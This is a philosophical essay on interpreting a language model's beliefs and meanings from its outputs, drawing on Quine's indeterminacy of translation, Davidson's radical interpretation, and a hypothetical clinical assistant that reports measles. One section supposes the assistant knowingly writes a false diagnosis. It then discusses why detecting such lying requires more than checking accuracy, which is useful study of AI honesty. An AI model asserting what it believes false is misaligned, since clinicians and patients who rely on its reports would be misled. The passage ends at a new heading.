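# Interpreting an AI system's beliefs from its outputs: indeterminacy of interpretation and holism

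## The problem of reading beliefs off a model's words

Interpreting an AI system's beliefs from its outputs means working out what the system takes to be true, and what it means by its words, from the text it produces and the choices it makes. Philosophers first worked on this task for human speakers. In 1960 W. V. Quine asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language by watching its speakers, and argued that their behaviour does not fix one correct translation. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis widened the problem to *radical interpretation*, the task of working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings with none of them given. Two ideas from that work bear directly on language models. Indeterminacy is the claim that several incompatible interpretations of a speaker can fit all the facts, so that there is no further fact about which is right. Holism is a family of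 views on which sentences, beliefs or meanings have to be taken together rather than one at a time.

The problem is easy to miss because a language model writes fluent English. An interpreter who takes the output at face value assumes that the words have their ordinary English meanings and that the model is sincere, and either assumption could be wrong.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text and returns, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Training sets the numbers that define the function, called *weights*, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to another. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the computer calculates from the weights and a particular text, so they differ from text to text. A sampling program then picks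 a token, usually one of the more probable ones, and adds it to the text. The calculation runs again on the longer text, once for each token in the answer.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that reads a patient's notes and writes a short assessment. After "This patient has", the model might give a probability of 0.7 to "measles", 0.1 to "a" and 0.04 to "rubella", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. (The figures are invented.) The 0.7 is a probability about the next piece of text, not the model's confidence in the diagnosis. Some of the 0.1 on "a" may belong to continuations such as "a measles infection", which give the same diagnosis. If the hospital wanted its assessments in French, the English word "measles" would get almost no probability, regardless of what the model believed about the patient.

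Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes it, the model learns to predict what comes next from an opening stretch of a document, such as a book. At this stage, it will continue a case report or a hospital drama in the way such texts usually go. Developers then train it further, on dialogues and on judgements of its answers, so that it produces good "Assistant" turns in a conversation with a user. Anthropic holds that the finished system can be viewed as a model simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits do much to determine how the system behaves. Nobody has to write in a definition of "measles" or a list of things for the model to believe at any stage, so if there are beliefs and meanings in the model, an interpreter has to find them afterwards.

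### Three questions about one sentence

When a clinical AI assistant writes "This patient has measles," a reader can ask what the sentence means, what the model means by it, and whether the model believes it.

The sentence gets its meaning from English. It is true if the patient in question has measles, a particular viral disease, and false otherwise. A competent reader knows this much without knowing who or what wrote the sentence.

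The model could mean something else by the sentence. People sometimes use words in their own way, as when a small child calls every four-legged animal a dog. If the child says "There's a dog" about a sheep, the sentence is false in English, but what the child means may be true. A model might likewise have learned a use of "measles" that partly matches everyone else's but differs in cases nobody has checked.

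Knowing what a sentence means does not settle whether the speaker believes it. An actor playing a doctor can say a line about a patient, using every word in its usual sense, without believing it, and so can a liar. Language models write fiction and sample letters on request, and the same sentence would look no different there than in a sincere statement.

Philosophers use the term *propositional attitudes* for states, such as believing or wanting, that are directed at something that can be true or false. The *content* of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case, and the content of a sentence is what someone who sincerely asserts it claims to be the case. The same content can go with different attitudes. A doctor may believe that a patient has measles, fear it, or suppose it to see what would follow. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025)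 argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both its attitudes and their contents. Knowing that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system is not enough, because the system could be representing either *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Knowing that the system represents a war is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

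Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. A person can also hold a belief without actively judging it to be true, as when someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, these standing beliefs would be in the weights and active judgements in the activations.

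Some readers will object that a language model has no mind and so believes nothing. Chalmers offers a way to postpone that dispute. Engineers already speak of a system's "models" and "goals" without implying a mind, and even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees and aims at 70. The question about content remains when we use these terms. If the clinical assistant has a model of the patient, we can still ask what the patient is like according to that model, and whether the model includes measles.

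### Why belief and meaning have to be solved for together

A speaker's words reveal her beliefs only to someone who knows what she means by them. An interpreter can learn what she means by watching which sentences she accepts in which circumstances, but only if the interpreter knows what she takes the circumstances to be, which is part of what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* presents this circle as the basic problem of radical interpretation. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes and what her words mean together, since neither can be settled first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson's description of a speaker's holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", which are what her words mean and what she believes about the world. The interpreter observes only their joint result.

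The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean *green* by the word and be right about emeralds, or she may mean *blue*, as others do, and be wrong about them. The clinical assistant raises the same difficulty. Suppose it writes "This patient has measles" about a patient who has caught measles but has not yet developed the rash, which appears some days after the first symptoms. If the assistant uses "measles" as doctors do, it has expressed a true belief. If it uses the word for any rash at all, it has expressed the false belief that this patient has a rash. For a patient who has only a heat rash, the belief would be false on the first interpretation and true on the second.

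| The patient's condition | If the model means measles by "measles" | If the model means any rash by "measles" |
|---|---|---|
| Measles, before the rash appears | True belief that the patient has measles | False belief that the patient has a rash |
| Heat rash, without measles | False belief that the patient has measles | True belief that the patient has a rash |

The output is the same in all four cells, so knowing the patient's real condition does not help to choose between the columns.

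More output helps, up to a point. Suppose the assistant is given the notes on a patient with an obvious heat rash and says that this is not measles. That answer counts against the any-rash reading, but an interpreter can keep the reading by adding that the model believes this patient has no rash. If the assistant then writes that the patient's arms are covered in red spots, the interpreter also has to find an unusual meaning for "red spots", or a stranger set of beliefs about what a rash is. Every repair of this kind creates the need for another. Most people would rightly drop the any-rash reading after two or three of them, but their justification rests partly on the assumption that the model gets obvious things mostly right and does not hold absurd combinations of beliefs. Philosophers call this assumption *charity*. It does not come from the output alone, and whether it suits a language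 model as well as it suits a person is open to argument.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

When two interpretations fit everything an interpreter has seen, she may lack the evidence that would show which one is right, or there may be no fact about which one is right.

*Underdetermination* occurs when the available evidence fits several theories, though only one may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a shopping example. You spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. I can work out that you did not buy six oranges, but not whether you bought eight apples and one orange, six and two, four and three, or two and four. The interpreter's problem has the same form, one equation with two unknowns. But your bag contains a definite number of oranges, which I could find out by looking.

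*Indeterminacy* is the situation where several incompatible interpretations fit all the facts, and no further fact makes one of them right. For example, nothing in the play settles whether Hamlet has a mole on his back, and McGinn observes in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* that Hamlet has no existence apart from the text. One production may cast an actor with a mole and another an actor without one. Both are faithful to every line, and better scholarship would not show that either was right about the mole.

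McGinn doubts that fiction is a good model for language, and he has a point. A character in a play has gaps where a real person would have properties. The rival readings of "measles" have no such gaps, since measles and having a rash are both definite conditions. If anything is indeterminate, it is which of the two the word means. So the Hamlet case shows only what it is like for a question to have no answer.

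Moore gives a stricter definition in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. He considers two contradictory accounts, one of them true, that are compatible with all the same possible evidence. If some fact makes that one true and the other false, the choice between them is *merely* underdetermined. If there is no such fact, the choice is indeterminate. By this standard the fruit was an easy case, because looking in the bag would have settled the question. In the hard cases, a choice remains even after every possible observation has been made.

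The difference determines what an investigator should do next. She can reduce underdetermination by asking the model more questions, offering it choices, or examining its activations, but none of this would help with indeterminacy, since there would be nothing left to find. Whether the model uses "measles" for measles or for any rash is probably a case of underdetermination, and a fairly shallow one, because asking about a few dozen well-chosen patients would make the any-rash reading very implausible. Quine's claim concerned rival interpretations that survive every such test, and he concluded that there is no fact about which of them is correct. Davidson accepted that rivals survive but thought this was harmless, just as it is harmless that the same fever is 39 degrees in Celsius and 102.2 in Fahrenheit. Even on Quine's view, the model's words could not mean just anything. Asking the model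 about patients with broken legs would quickly rule out a reading on which "measles" means a broken leg.

### Three kinds of holism

The repairs to the any-rash reading worked by changing one attribution to protect another, which raises the issue of holism. Writers use "holism" for at least three separate views.

*Confirmation holism* is the view that evidence tests sentences only in groups. For example, a negative blood test counts against "This patient has measles" only if the laboratory did not mix up the samples and the test can detect an infection that early. *Attitude holism* is the view that an interpreter can attribute an attitude only together with many others, so nothing could believe that a patient has measles while having no other beliefs about illness or patients. *Meaning holism* is the view that what an expression means depends on how the speaker uses all the others, so a change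 in how the assistant uses "virus" or "contagious" would change, perhaps very slightly, what it means by "measles".

Meaning holism is by far the most contested of the three, and it does not follow from confirmation holism alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes an argument from confirmation holism to meaning holism that adds the premise that a sentence's meaning is the method of verifying it. Another argument for meaning holism starts from inferentialism, the view that expressions get their meaning from the inferences they are used in. A reader can reject both premises and still agree with Quine about how evidence works.

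### What depends on the answer

Suppose an auditor finds that the clinical assistant has written "This patient has measles" about a man with a heat rash. An accuracy score counts this as one error, but it could have happened in three ways. The assistant may have misjudged the man's condition, in which case it needs better medical training. It may have correctly judged that he has a heat rash but used the wrong word for it, which would have consequences for every other report that uses the word. Or it may have recognised the heat rash, known what "measles" means, and written the falsehood anyway. The last case is the alarming one, and the auditor can't distinguish it from the others by reading the sentence alone.

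To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false. A test for lying therefore has to establish what the model's assertion meant and, by some means other than that assertion, what the model believes. A test that only compares the model's statements with the truth measures accuracy rather than honesty. A model that sincerely repeats a common medical myth would fail it, and a model that meant to deceive but had its facts wrong could pass.

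People make the same assumptions informally when they trust a model's output. A nurse who reads the assessment and moves the patient to an isolation room assumes that "measles" means to the model what it means to her, and that the model was describing this patient rather than composing an example. If the model used the word for any rash, she would isolate people with eczema, and she might send a child with early measles, who has a fever but no rash yet, back to a full waiting room. In audits for bias, the model's attitude matters as much as the content. Chalmers points out that a system may represent the members of some group as often being denied loans because it believes this happens or because it has this as a goal.

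One way to study the question empirically is to test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They report that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that this kind of predictability generally rises with capability. This is evidence against the view that a model's answers are too scattered for the concept of belief to apply, but it is weaker evidence about what the beliefs are about. A number that predicts how the clinical assistant will answer questions containing the word "measles" does so equally well whether an observer labels it "credence that the patient has measles" or "credence that the patient has a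 rash". The observer chooses the label by reading the prompts and answers as ordinary English, and so has settled on a translation before the measurement starts.

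## Quine's argument that behaviour does not fix translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned. She knows no related language that could help her, so she has to work from what happens around the speakers and how they respond to it. Quine called this task *radical translation*. Her aim is a *translation manual*, which pairs every sentence of their language with a sentence of her own.

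Quine claimed that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but disagree about what many of the sentences mean. These dispositions include what speakers would say if asked, as well as what they do say, so collecting more examples would not help the linguists choose between the manuals. Each manual would give translations that the other rules out, which goes beyond the familiar fact that a translator can choose between several paraphrases. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine described the conflict in more practical terms, saying that anyone who switched between the two manuals from one sentence to the next would end up with incoherent English.

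### What the linguist can find out

A rabbit runs past, and one of the speakers says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and see whether he agrees. Waiting for him to talk isn't enough. Suppose his language has separate words for animals, white things and rabbits. If he uses one of them when a white rabbit appears, she still doesn't know whether he would have accepted the other two.

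To do that, she must recognise agreement, and gestures are a poor guide, since a nod does not mean yes everywhere. Suppose people answer her questions with either "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat back things they have just said. If they usually answer "Evet", that is probably their word for yes. If all her later work goes badly, she can go back and try "Yok" as yes instead.

Quine then defined a technical substitute for meaning. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, consists of two sets, all the stimulations that would prompt him to assent to the sentence and all those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching his eyes, together with whatever reaches his other senses. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. A stimulation counts as prompting assent only if it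 can change the speaker's verdict from no to yes. This condition matters for a sentence like "Someone is away tracking a giraffe", which he might accept all day, whatever was in front of him.

Even so, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match perfectly. Quine imagined a local fly that is usually found near rabbits. The speakers know this, so when they see the fly above moving grass they accept "Gavagai", while the linguist would not yet accept "Rabbit". One could say that the fly is part of what "gavagai" means, or that its link to rabbits is a fact all the speakers know. Quine rejected any sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and he held that nothing in the speakers' behaviour favours either description, so the linguist has to accept a close match.

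*Observation sentences* are sentences whose stimulus meaning hardly varies from one speaker to another. "Red" is a very good example and "Rabbit" a fairly good one. "Bachelor" is a bad one, because whether people assent to it on seeing a man's face depends on what they already know about him. It does have the same stimulus meaning as "Unmarried man" for any one speaker, so an outsider could discover that the two go together without learning what either means. Translation has to start from observation sentences, and a language model that takes in only text does not provide any, because everything that could prompt its assent is already in words.

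The linguist can also identify some logical words. An expression works as "not" if adding it to a short sentence that people accept gives one that they reject, and the other way round. It works as "and" if people accept the compound exactly when they accept both parts, and as "or" if they reject the compound exactly when they reject both parts. Under these tests, no linguist could discover a people who believe things of the form "p and not p", because words that people used in that way would fail the test for "and" or the test for "not". Quine concluded that the linguist should blame the translation, which is an early version of the principle of charity. "All" and "some" are harder to identify, because a sentence like "All rabbits are timid" is about the objects that "rabbit" applies to, and stimulus meaning does not settle which objects those are.

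Quine later stopped relying on the idea that two people receive the same stimulation, because they have no nerve endings in common and it is unclear what "the same" would mean. In *Pursuit of Truth*, the linguist instead imagines herself in the speaker's position and asks what she would say there. She judges her translation manual by whether conversation goes smoothly when she uses it.

### Where the evidence runs out

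So far the linguist can translate observation sentences and some logical words. She can also pick out sentences that people accept whatever happens, and pairs of sentences that a speaker always accepts or rejects together. Most of what people say falls into none of these groups. To translate the rest, she cuts what she has heard into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings *analytical hypotheses*. Together they form a dictionary and a grammar that generate a translation for each of the language's infinitely many sentences.

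The hypotheses have to agree with everything she has already established, but that covers only a small part of what they generate, and she has no independent way to check the rest. Her manual may handle thousands of new sentences without trouble. Quine thought that this should not reassure her, because it is not evidence that the translations are right where nothing could count as a mistranslation.

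Quine thought the linguist could be mistaken about whether "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, has roughly the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", but he held that with a typical analytical hypothesis there is nothing to be mistaken about.

Linguists have rules for choosing between translations. If a language has a short expression and a long one, and one means "rabbit" and the other "rabbit part", they will translate the short one as "rabbit". Quine accepted this rule as a practical way to produce a translation, but he denied that it was a discovery about how people speak.

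### Gavagai

The best-known part of the argument concerns single words. Even if the sentence "Gavagai" matches the sentence "Rabbit", the linguist still does not know what the word "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to rabbits, to *rabbit stages* (brief, successive slices of a rabbit's life), or to *undetached rabbit parts*, such as an ear still on the rabbit. It could even name the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Whenever one of these is in view, the others are too, and anyone who points at one points at them all.

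An obvious test is to point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has to ask in the speaker's language, using words she takes to mean "is the same as". If those words mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. Here, as with the any-rash reading of "measles", an interpreter can keep one attribution by changing another.

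Quine called this result the *inscrutability of reference*, and later said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name. Readers can easily confuse it with his claim about whole sentences. In *Pursuit of Truth* he remarked that "gavagai" had come to stand for the claim about sentences, which he never meant it to illustrate, because the sentence "Gavagai" has a perfectly good translation.

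### The permutation argument

A more general argument uses only ordinary objects and changes which word refers to which object, so it does not rely on candidates as strange as rabbit stages.

Suppose a tiny language has three names, "measles", "mumps" and "rubella", and one predicate, "causes a rash". On the usual interpretation, each name refers to the disease we would expect, and the predicate is true of measles and rubella but not of mumps. A second interpretation replaces each disease with another, so that "measles" refers to mumps, "mumps" refers to rubella, and "rubella" refers to measles.

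If we reinterpreted only the names, the new interpretation would be easy to refute, because "Measles causes a rash" would be about mumps and would be false. But we can reinterpret the predicate in the same way. "Causes a rash" was true of measles and rubella, so we now take it to be true of the diseases that replaced them, mumps and measles.

| Sentence | Usual interpretation (predicate true of measles and rubella) | Shifted interpretation (predicate true of mumps and measles) |
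|---|---|---|
| "Measles causes a rash" | About measles: true | About mumps: true |
| "Mumps causes a rash" | About mumps: false | About rubella: false |
| "Rubella causes a rash" | About rubella: true | About measles: true |

Every sentence keeps its truth value, including longer ones. "Measles causes a rash and mumps does not" is true on both interpretations, because the truth of a sentence built with "and" and "not" depends only on whether its parts are true. "Something causes a rash" and "Not everything causes a rash" also stay true, because the shift uses each of the three diseases exactly once.

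The same method works for any number of objects. Let *f* be a function that sends each object to an object, so that every object is reached exactly once. If a name referred to *d*, let it now refer to *f*(*d*). If a predicate was true of certain objects, let it now be true of exactly the objects *f* sends those to. For a relation such as "is more contagious than", *f* applies to both members of each pair the relation was true of. A simple sentence is then true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one, because the predicate is now true of *f*(*d*) exactly when it was true of *d* before. Three diseases allow 3! − 1 = 5 such shifts, and twenty allow more than two quintillion.

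The two interpretations also agree in every other possible situation. If the measles virus mutated and no longer caused a rash, "Measles causes a rash" would become false on the usual interpretation. It would also become false on the shifted one, where the predicate is true of mumps only if measles, the disease that mumps replaced, causes a rash. In Quine's own example, we could take "Tabitha", the name of a cat, to refer to the entire universe apart from the cat, provided that we reinterpreted every other word for a physical object in the same way.

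This argument shows less than it may seem to, because both manuals give every sentence the same truth value. They could therefore never disagree about whether a patient has measles. The any-rash reading did change truth values, which is why further questions could count against it. Whether the permutation changes what a sentence means depends on what counts as its meaning. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, distinguishes a sentence's truth conditions from a structured proposition, which is built out of the things the sentence's words stand for. A permutation doesn't change the truth conditions, but it changes nearly all the structured propositions.

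### From theories to whole sentences

Quine called the indeterminacy of single words trivial. His controversial claim was about whole sentences, and he gave a second argument for it. Philosophers call this second argument the argument *from above*, because it starts with whole scientific theories. They call the argument about words the argument *from below*, because it starts with the parts of sentences.

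Quine's argument relies on confirmation holism. If evidence tests sentences only in groups, then a physicist whose prediction fails can save any one part of her theory by revising another. Different revisions lead to different theories, and Quine thought that some of these would make the same predictions about every possible observation. In a standard example from geometry, no measurement could distinguish the theory that space is curved from the theory that space is flat but a force bends light and distorts every measuring rod by just enough to make space look curved.

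Suppose the linguist believes the first theory and has already matched her observation sentences with those of the people she is studying. They also have a theoretical sentence, S. One manual translates it as "Space is curved". The other translates it as "Space is flat, and a force distorts our measuring rods", and translates the rest of their physics to fit. The two manuals agree about every observation, but given the linguist's own beliefs, S is true according to the first manual and false according to the second. She has already accepted a theory of space, so settling the physics does not help her choose between the manuals. Quine concluded that no fact makes either manual the right one.

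The argument has weak points. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine first held that such rival theories could contradict each other, but later came close to treating them as compatible. If they are compatible, two translations of S might both be true, and the manuals would conflict much less.

Nobody has produced two complete translation manuals for a real language. Quine explained that this would mean doing an enormous job twice, but he mentioned two artificial examples. Levy's uses unusual geometries, and Quine found it plausible. Massey's simpler manual interprets a person who asserts "It is cold and it is wet" as *denying* "It is not cold or it is not wet", and treats everything else the person says the same way. This manual conflicts with the ordinary one on every sentence, but Quine objected that it reverses assertion and denial for no good reason.

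Bostrom complains that Quine never said exactly what counts as evidence for a translation manual. A linguist can often simplify a people's grammar by attributing odder beliefs to them, and Quine gave no rule for how much oddity is too much. Bostrom suspects that there is fairly little indeterminacy. He also points out that large and small differences need separate treatment. A sentence could be definitely about reindeer even if it is indeterminate exactly which borderline animals count as reindeer.

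### Chomsky: this is ordinary underdetermination

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that every science goes beyond its evidence, and that this is no more reason to deny that there are facts about translation than to deny that there are facts about trees. Yoes describes a similar complaint, that meaning could be a theoretical notion like many others in science, and that Quine of all people should not have insisted on reducing it to behaviour.

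Quine replied that translation is underdetermined twice, first by the evidence and again by the facts about nature. The evidence doesn't settle which theory of nature is true, but once we adopt one, we use it to determine what the facts are. Quine thought that even the whole truth about nature would not settle the choice between translation manuals. Because he held that all facts depend on physical facts, he concluded that there is no fact about which of the remaining manuals is correct.

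This reply works only if the physical facts that bear on meaning are facts about behaviour. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains why Quine thought they were. Quine thought that when we say what another person's word refers to, we are just recommending a way to pair his words with ours, so if two pairings do the job equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. If reference were instead a hidden relation between a word and an object, which held whether or not anyone could detect it, as the relation between a father and a child does, two equally good manuals would show only that we lacked evidence.

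Quine limited the evidence to behaviour mainly because of how people learn to talk. Children hear what others say in situations that both can observe, and others correct them on the same basis. He thought there was nothing in meaning beyond what can be learned this way. This argument shows that children have to learn from public evidence, but it is not conclusive, because two children might learn from the same evidence and still end up in different states. Quine accepted this, and even allowed that a bilingual person could have a particular translation scheme in her nervous system. He replied that another bilingual could have a different scheme and speak each language in exactly the same way.

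Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that if correct translation requires only matching observation sentences, indeterminacy follows at once and the underdetermination of physics adds nothing. If correct translation requires more than that, he argued, the underdetermination of physics is not enough to prove indeterminacy. Kirk seems right that the argument from above depends mainly on its premise about which facts matter, so a reader who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the argument.

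### Evans: words have to combine

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that an interpreter also has to explain how words work together. Suppose the speakers have a word that seems to mean "white" and accept "white gavagai" only when the whole rabbit is white. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", they ought to accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part, but they don't.

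Someone defending the rabbit-part manual could translate the speakers' word for "white" as "part of a white rabbit". But the speakers also use that word for snow and huts, so the manual has to translate it one way next to "gavagai" and other ways elsewhere, while the ordinary manual uses a single translation. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand combinations of words they have never heard before, and a theory that gives one word several meanings explains this badly.

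Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard have defended Quine on this point, arguing that further adjustments could always make an alternative manual fit, however peculiar it became. Evans still has a good case against the rabbit-parts translation, because an interpreter has a reason to prefer the simpler explanation. His objection is much less effective against the permutation argument, because a permutation shifts "white" in the same way whatever noun it goes with. The shifted interpretation sounds complicated when we describe it in English, but Quine could answer that this only shows how far it is from our own way of talking.

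### Searle: I know what I mean

Quine's argument also applies to English. A linguist with two rival manuals could translate an English sentence into the foreign language using one, then back into English using the other, and get a different English sentence. John Searle found this absurd. He argued in 1987 that he knows he means a rabbit and not a rabbit part when he says "rabbit", so if behaviourism implies that there is no such difference, behaviourism is false.

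Quine agreed that his thesis follows from behaviourism, but denied that this counts against behaviourism. He also denied that the thesis leaves speakers unsure what their own words refer to. In *Pursuit of Truth* he says that if we take our own language at face value, "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and there is no further question to settle.

George argues that Quine can consistently call the reference of a neighbour's word indeterminate but not the reference of his own, even if the neighbour, Smith, speaks English exactly as Quine does. This can sound like special pleading, but George replies that the two cases involve different questions. Asking what Smith's word refers to is asking for a translation, and there may be several good ones. "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits", said about one's own language, is a triviality that any speaker of the language will accept. If Quine imagined himself in Smith's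 place, he would be taking a different language as his own.

George's explanation makes Quine consistent, but I don't think it answers Searle. Searle claims to know that he is thinking about one kind of thing and not another, which is more than accepting the trivial sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits". That sentence stays true under any permutation of reference, as long as we reinterpret "refers to" along with everything else. Anyone who treats Searle's knowledge of his own meaning as a basic fact will see that knowledge as a reason to reject Quine's behaviourism.

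George thinks Quine has a more serious problem with assent. All the evidence for a manual consists of what people assent to and dissent from, so assent has to be something observers can see. It can't be inner agreement, because Quine ruled that out as evidence. Quine once suggested identifying assent with the activity of certain muscle fibres, but observers can't see those without surgery either. If George is right, the linguist is already interpreting when she decides that "Evet" means yes.

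### What follows for belief

Indeterminacy of translation would affect beliefs as well as sentences. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* collects several later remarks in which Quine says he was attacking the idea of a proposition, a meaning that a sentence shares with all its correct translations. Philosophers often think of the content of a belief as such a proposition.

Darmstadter (1974) shows how strange this result is in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*. Suppose a man sincerely accepts the sentence S, and two equally correct manuals translate it as A and as B, where A is true and B is false. If A is a correct translation of S, then believing S is the same as believing A, and likewise for B. Believing A is therefore the same as believing B, so a true belief is the same as a false one.

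Quine did not think this refuted him. In a passage from 1970 that Darmstadter quotes, Quine considers a foreigner whom we could translate as believing either of two physical theories that fit all possible data. He doubts that it even makes sense to ask which theory the foreigner really believes. *The intentionality of observation* (1973) applies the same point to desires and motives. We can ask a person what she wants, but we then have to translate her answer.

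Indeterminacy of translation leaves a speaker's theoretical beliefs most in doubt. Quine held that the more directly a sentence depends on what a speaker can see or hear, the less its translations can differ. The linguist can therefore say with some confidence that a man who accepts "Gavagai" believes there is a rabbit nearby, even if she cannot say whether he divides the world into rabbits or rabbit stages.

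Darmstadter thinks that even this indeterminacy would tend to disappear, because people need to predict what others will do. He treats a belief as a set of brain states, and supposes that each speaker has a mechanism by which his brain state determines which sentences he accepts. Two speakers, X and Y, might then accept the same sentence while in quite different brain states. X predicts what Y will do by imagining what he himself would do if he accepted the sentences Y accepts. If their mechanisms differ, X imagines the wrong state and may predict the wrong action.

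Darmstadter proves that X could not correct this just by learning everything that Y accepts. Let B₁(S) be the set of brain states that count as believing S in people like X, and B₂(S) the set that counts as believing S in people like Y. Suppose that Y accepts the sentences S₁ to Sₙ, and that his brain state, *b*, is in B₂(S₁) but not in B₁(S₁). Then *b* is in the overlap of B₂(S₁) to B₂(Sₙ), because Y believes all these sentences. But it is not in the overlap of B₁(S₁) to B₁(Sₙ), because it is missing from the first of them. So even with the full list, X is imagining a range of states that does not include Y's.

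The proof shows that the states differ, but not that they lead to different actions, which is what X needs to know. Darmstadter admits that his arguments make his conclusion at most somewhat probable.

Darmstadter has a stronger case with people who speak two languages. Suppose X and Y both know English as well as the language of S, and X translates S as "Space is curved" while Y translates it as "Space is flat, and a force distorts our measuring rods". When X hears Y accept S, he expects Y to accept "Space is curved" in English, but Y rejects it. A community of bilinguals would keep running into such surprises until everyone used the same translation scheme, and after that a linguist who proposed a different one would make bad predictions. Quine had said that two such bilinguals need differ only in how they translate, but Darmstadter argues that this difference leads them to make wrong predictions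 about each other.

He concedes that until the bilinguals settle on a scheme, neither translation is the real one. The eventual answer then looks more like a convention, such as driving on the left, than a discovery. His argument also doesn't help with the permuted diseases, because a permuted manual pairs the same whole sentences as the ordinary one and so leads to the same predictions about what anyone will accept.

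## Solving for belief and meaning together

A translation manual only pairs sentences with sentences, so someone could memorise one from Turkish into Finnish and still understand neither language. A radical interpreter also wants to say, in words she understands, what would make each of the speaker's sentences true, and what the speaker believes and desires. Davidson, Lewis and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett each described a way to do this. They started from different information and disagreed about how much indeterminacy would remain.

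### Davidson: begin with the sentences a speaker holds true

Suppose an interpreter who knows no German notices that a man holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and not otherwise. Holding a sentence true is an attitude, so Davidson gave his interpreter slightly more evidence than Quine gave the linguist. He thought this was acceptable because she can know that the man holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or which belief lies behind it. He also let her describe the circumstances in terms of rain and rabbits, whereas Quine described them in terms of stimulations.

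What a speaker holds true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, so an interpreter has to fix one to find the other. Davidson's solution was charity. If the speaker holds "Es regnet" true while standing in the rain, the interpreter assumes he believes it is raining and provisionally concludes that the sentence is true in his language if and only if it is raining.

The logician Alfred Tarski had used statements of this form to define truth for formal languages. He assumed that the right-hand side translates the left. Davidson could not assume this, because translation was part of what he wanted to explain, so he took truth as understood and used it to explain meaning.

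The interpreter ends up with a *theory of truth* for the speaker's language. It has a finite list of axioms about words and rules for combining them, from which she can derive the conditions under which each sentence he could use is true. For example, if "der Schnee" refers to snow and "ist weiss" is true of white things, then "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

These results can be correct without giving a sentence's meaning. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green, but the German sentence isn't about grass. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's interpreter can rule out this reading because "Schnee" appears in many other sentences, and the man uses it around snow and not around grass, so an axiom connecting it with grass would fail elsewhere.

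Davidson's principle of charity has two parts, which commentators call coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter should find the speaker's attitudes mostly consistent with each other. Under correspondence, she should find his beliefs about his surroundings mostly true. The aim is to make him intelligible, and sometimes attributing a false belief does this better than attributing a true one. If a rabbit is behind a high wall where the speaker cannot see it, she should not credit him with knowing that it is there.

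Davidson regarded charity as a requirement for interpreting anyone, not as a kindness. *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025) quotes his reason, which is that beliefs come in clusters, so anyone to whom I can rightly attribute one belief must have a pattern of beliefs much like mine. A man who believes it is raining must have some idea of what rain is, for instance that it is wet and falls from above. If he got all of that wrong, it would be hard to say his belief was about rain.

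Davidson accepted that several theories of truth would pass every test. As in the permutation argument, one interpreter can take "Rome" to refer to Rome and another can take it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as the second shifts "is a city in Italy" and every other predicate to match. Davidson compared such choices to the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each interpreter has to stick to her own scheme, but both describe the same facts. Davidson therefore saw no more reason to doubt the reality of meaning than the reality of temperature.

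The thermometer comparison suits "Rome" well but is less convincing for his other example, the speaker who calls emeralds "blue". Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides whether she means *green* and is right or means *blue* and is wrong. Two doctors who use different temperature scales can convert each other's readings and will never disagree about whether a patient has a fever, but the speaker's two interpreters disagree about whether she has made a mistake. If their theories are equally good, there is no fact about whether she has, which is much closer to Quine's position than the comparison suggests.

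### Lewis: begin with all the physical facts

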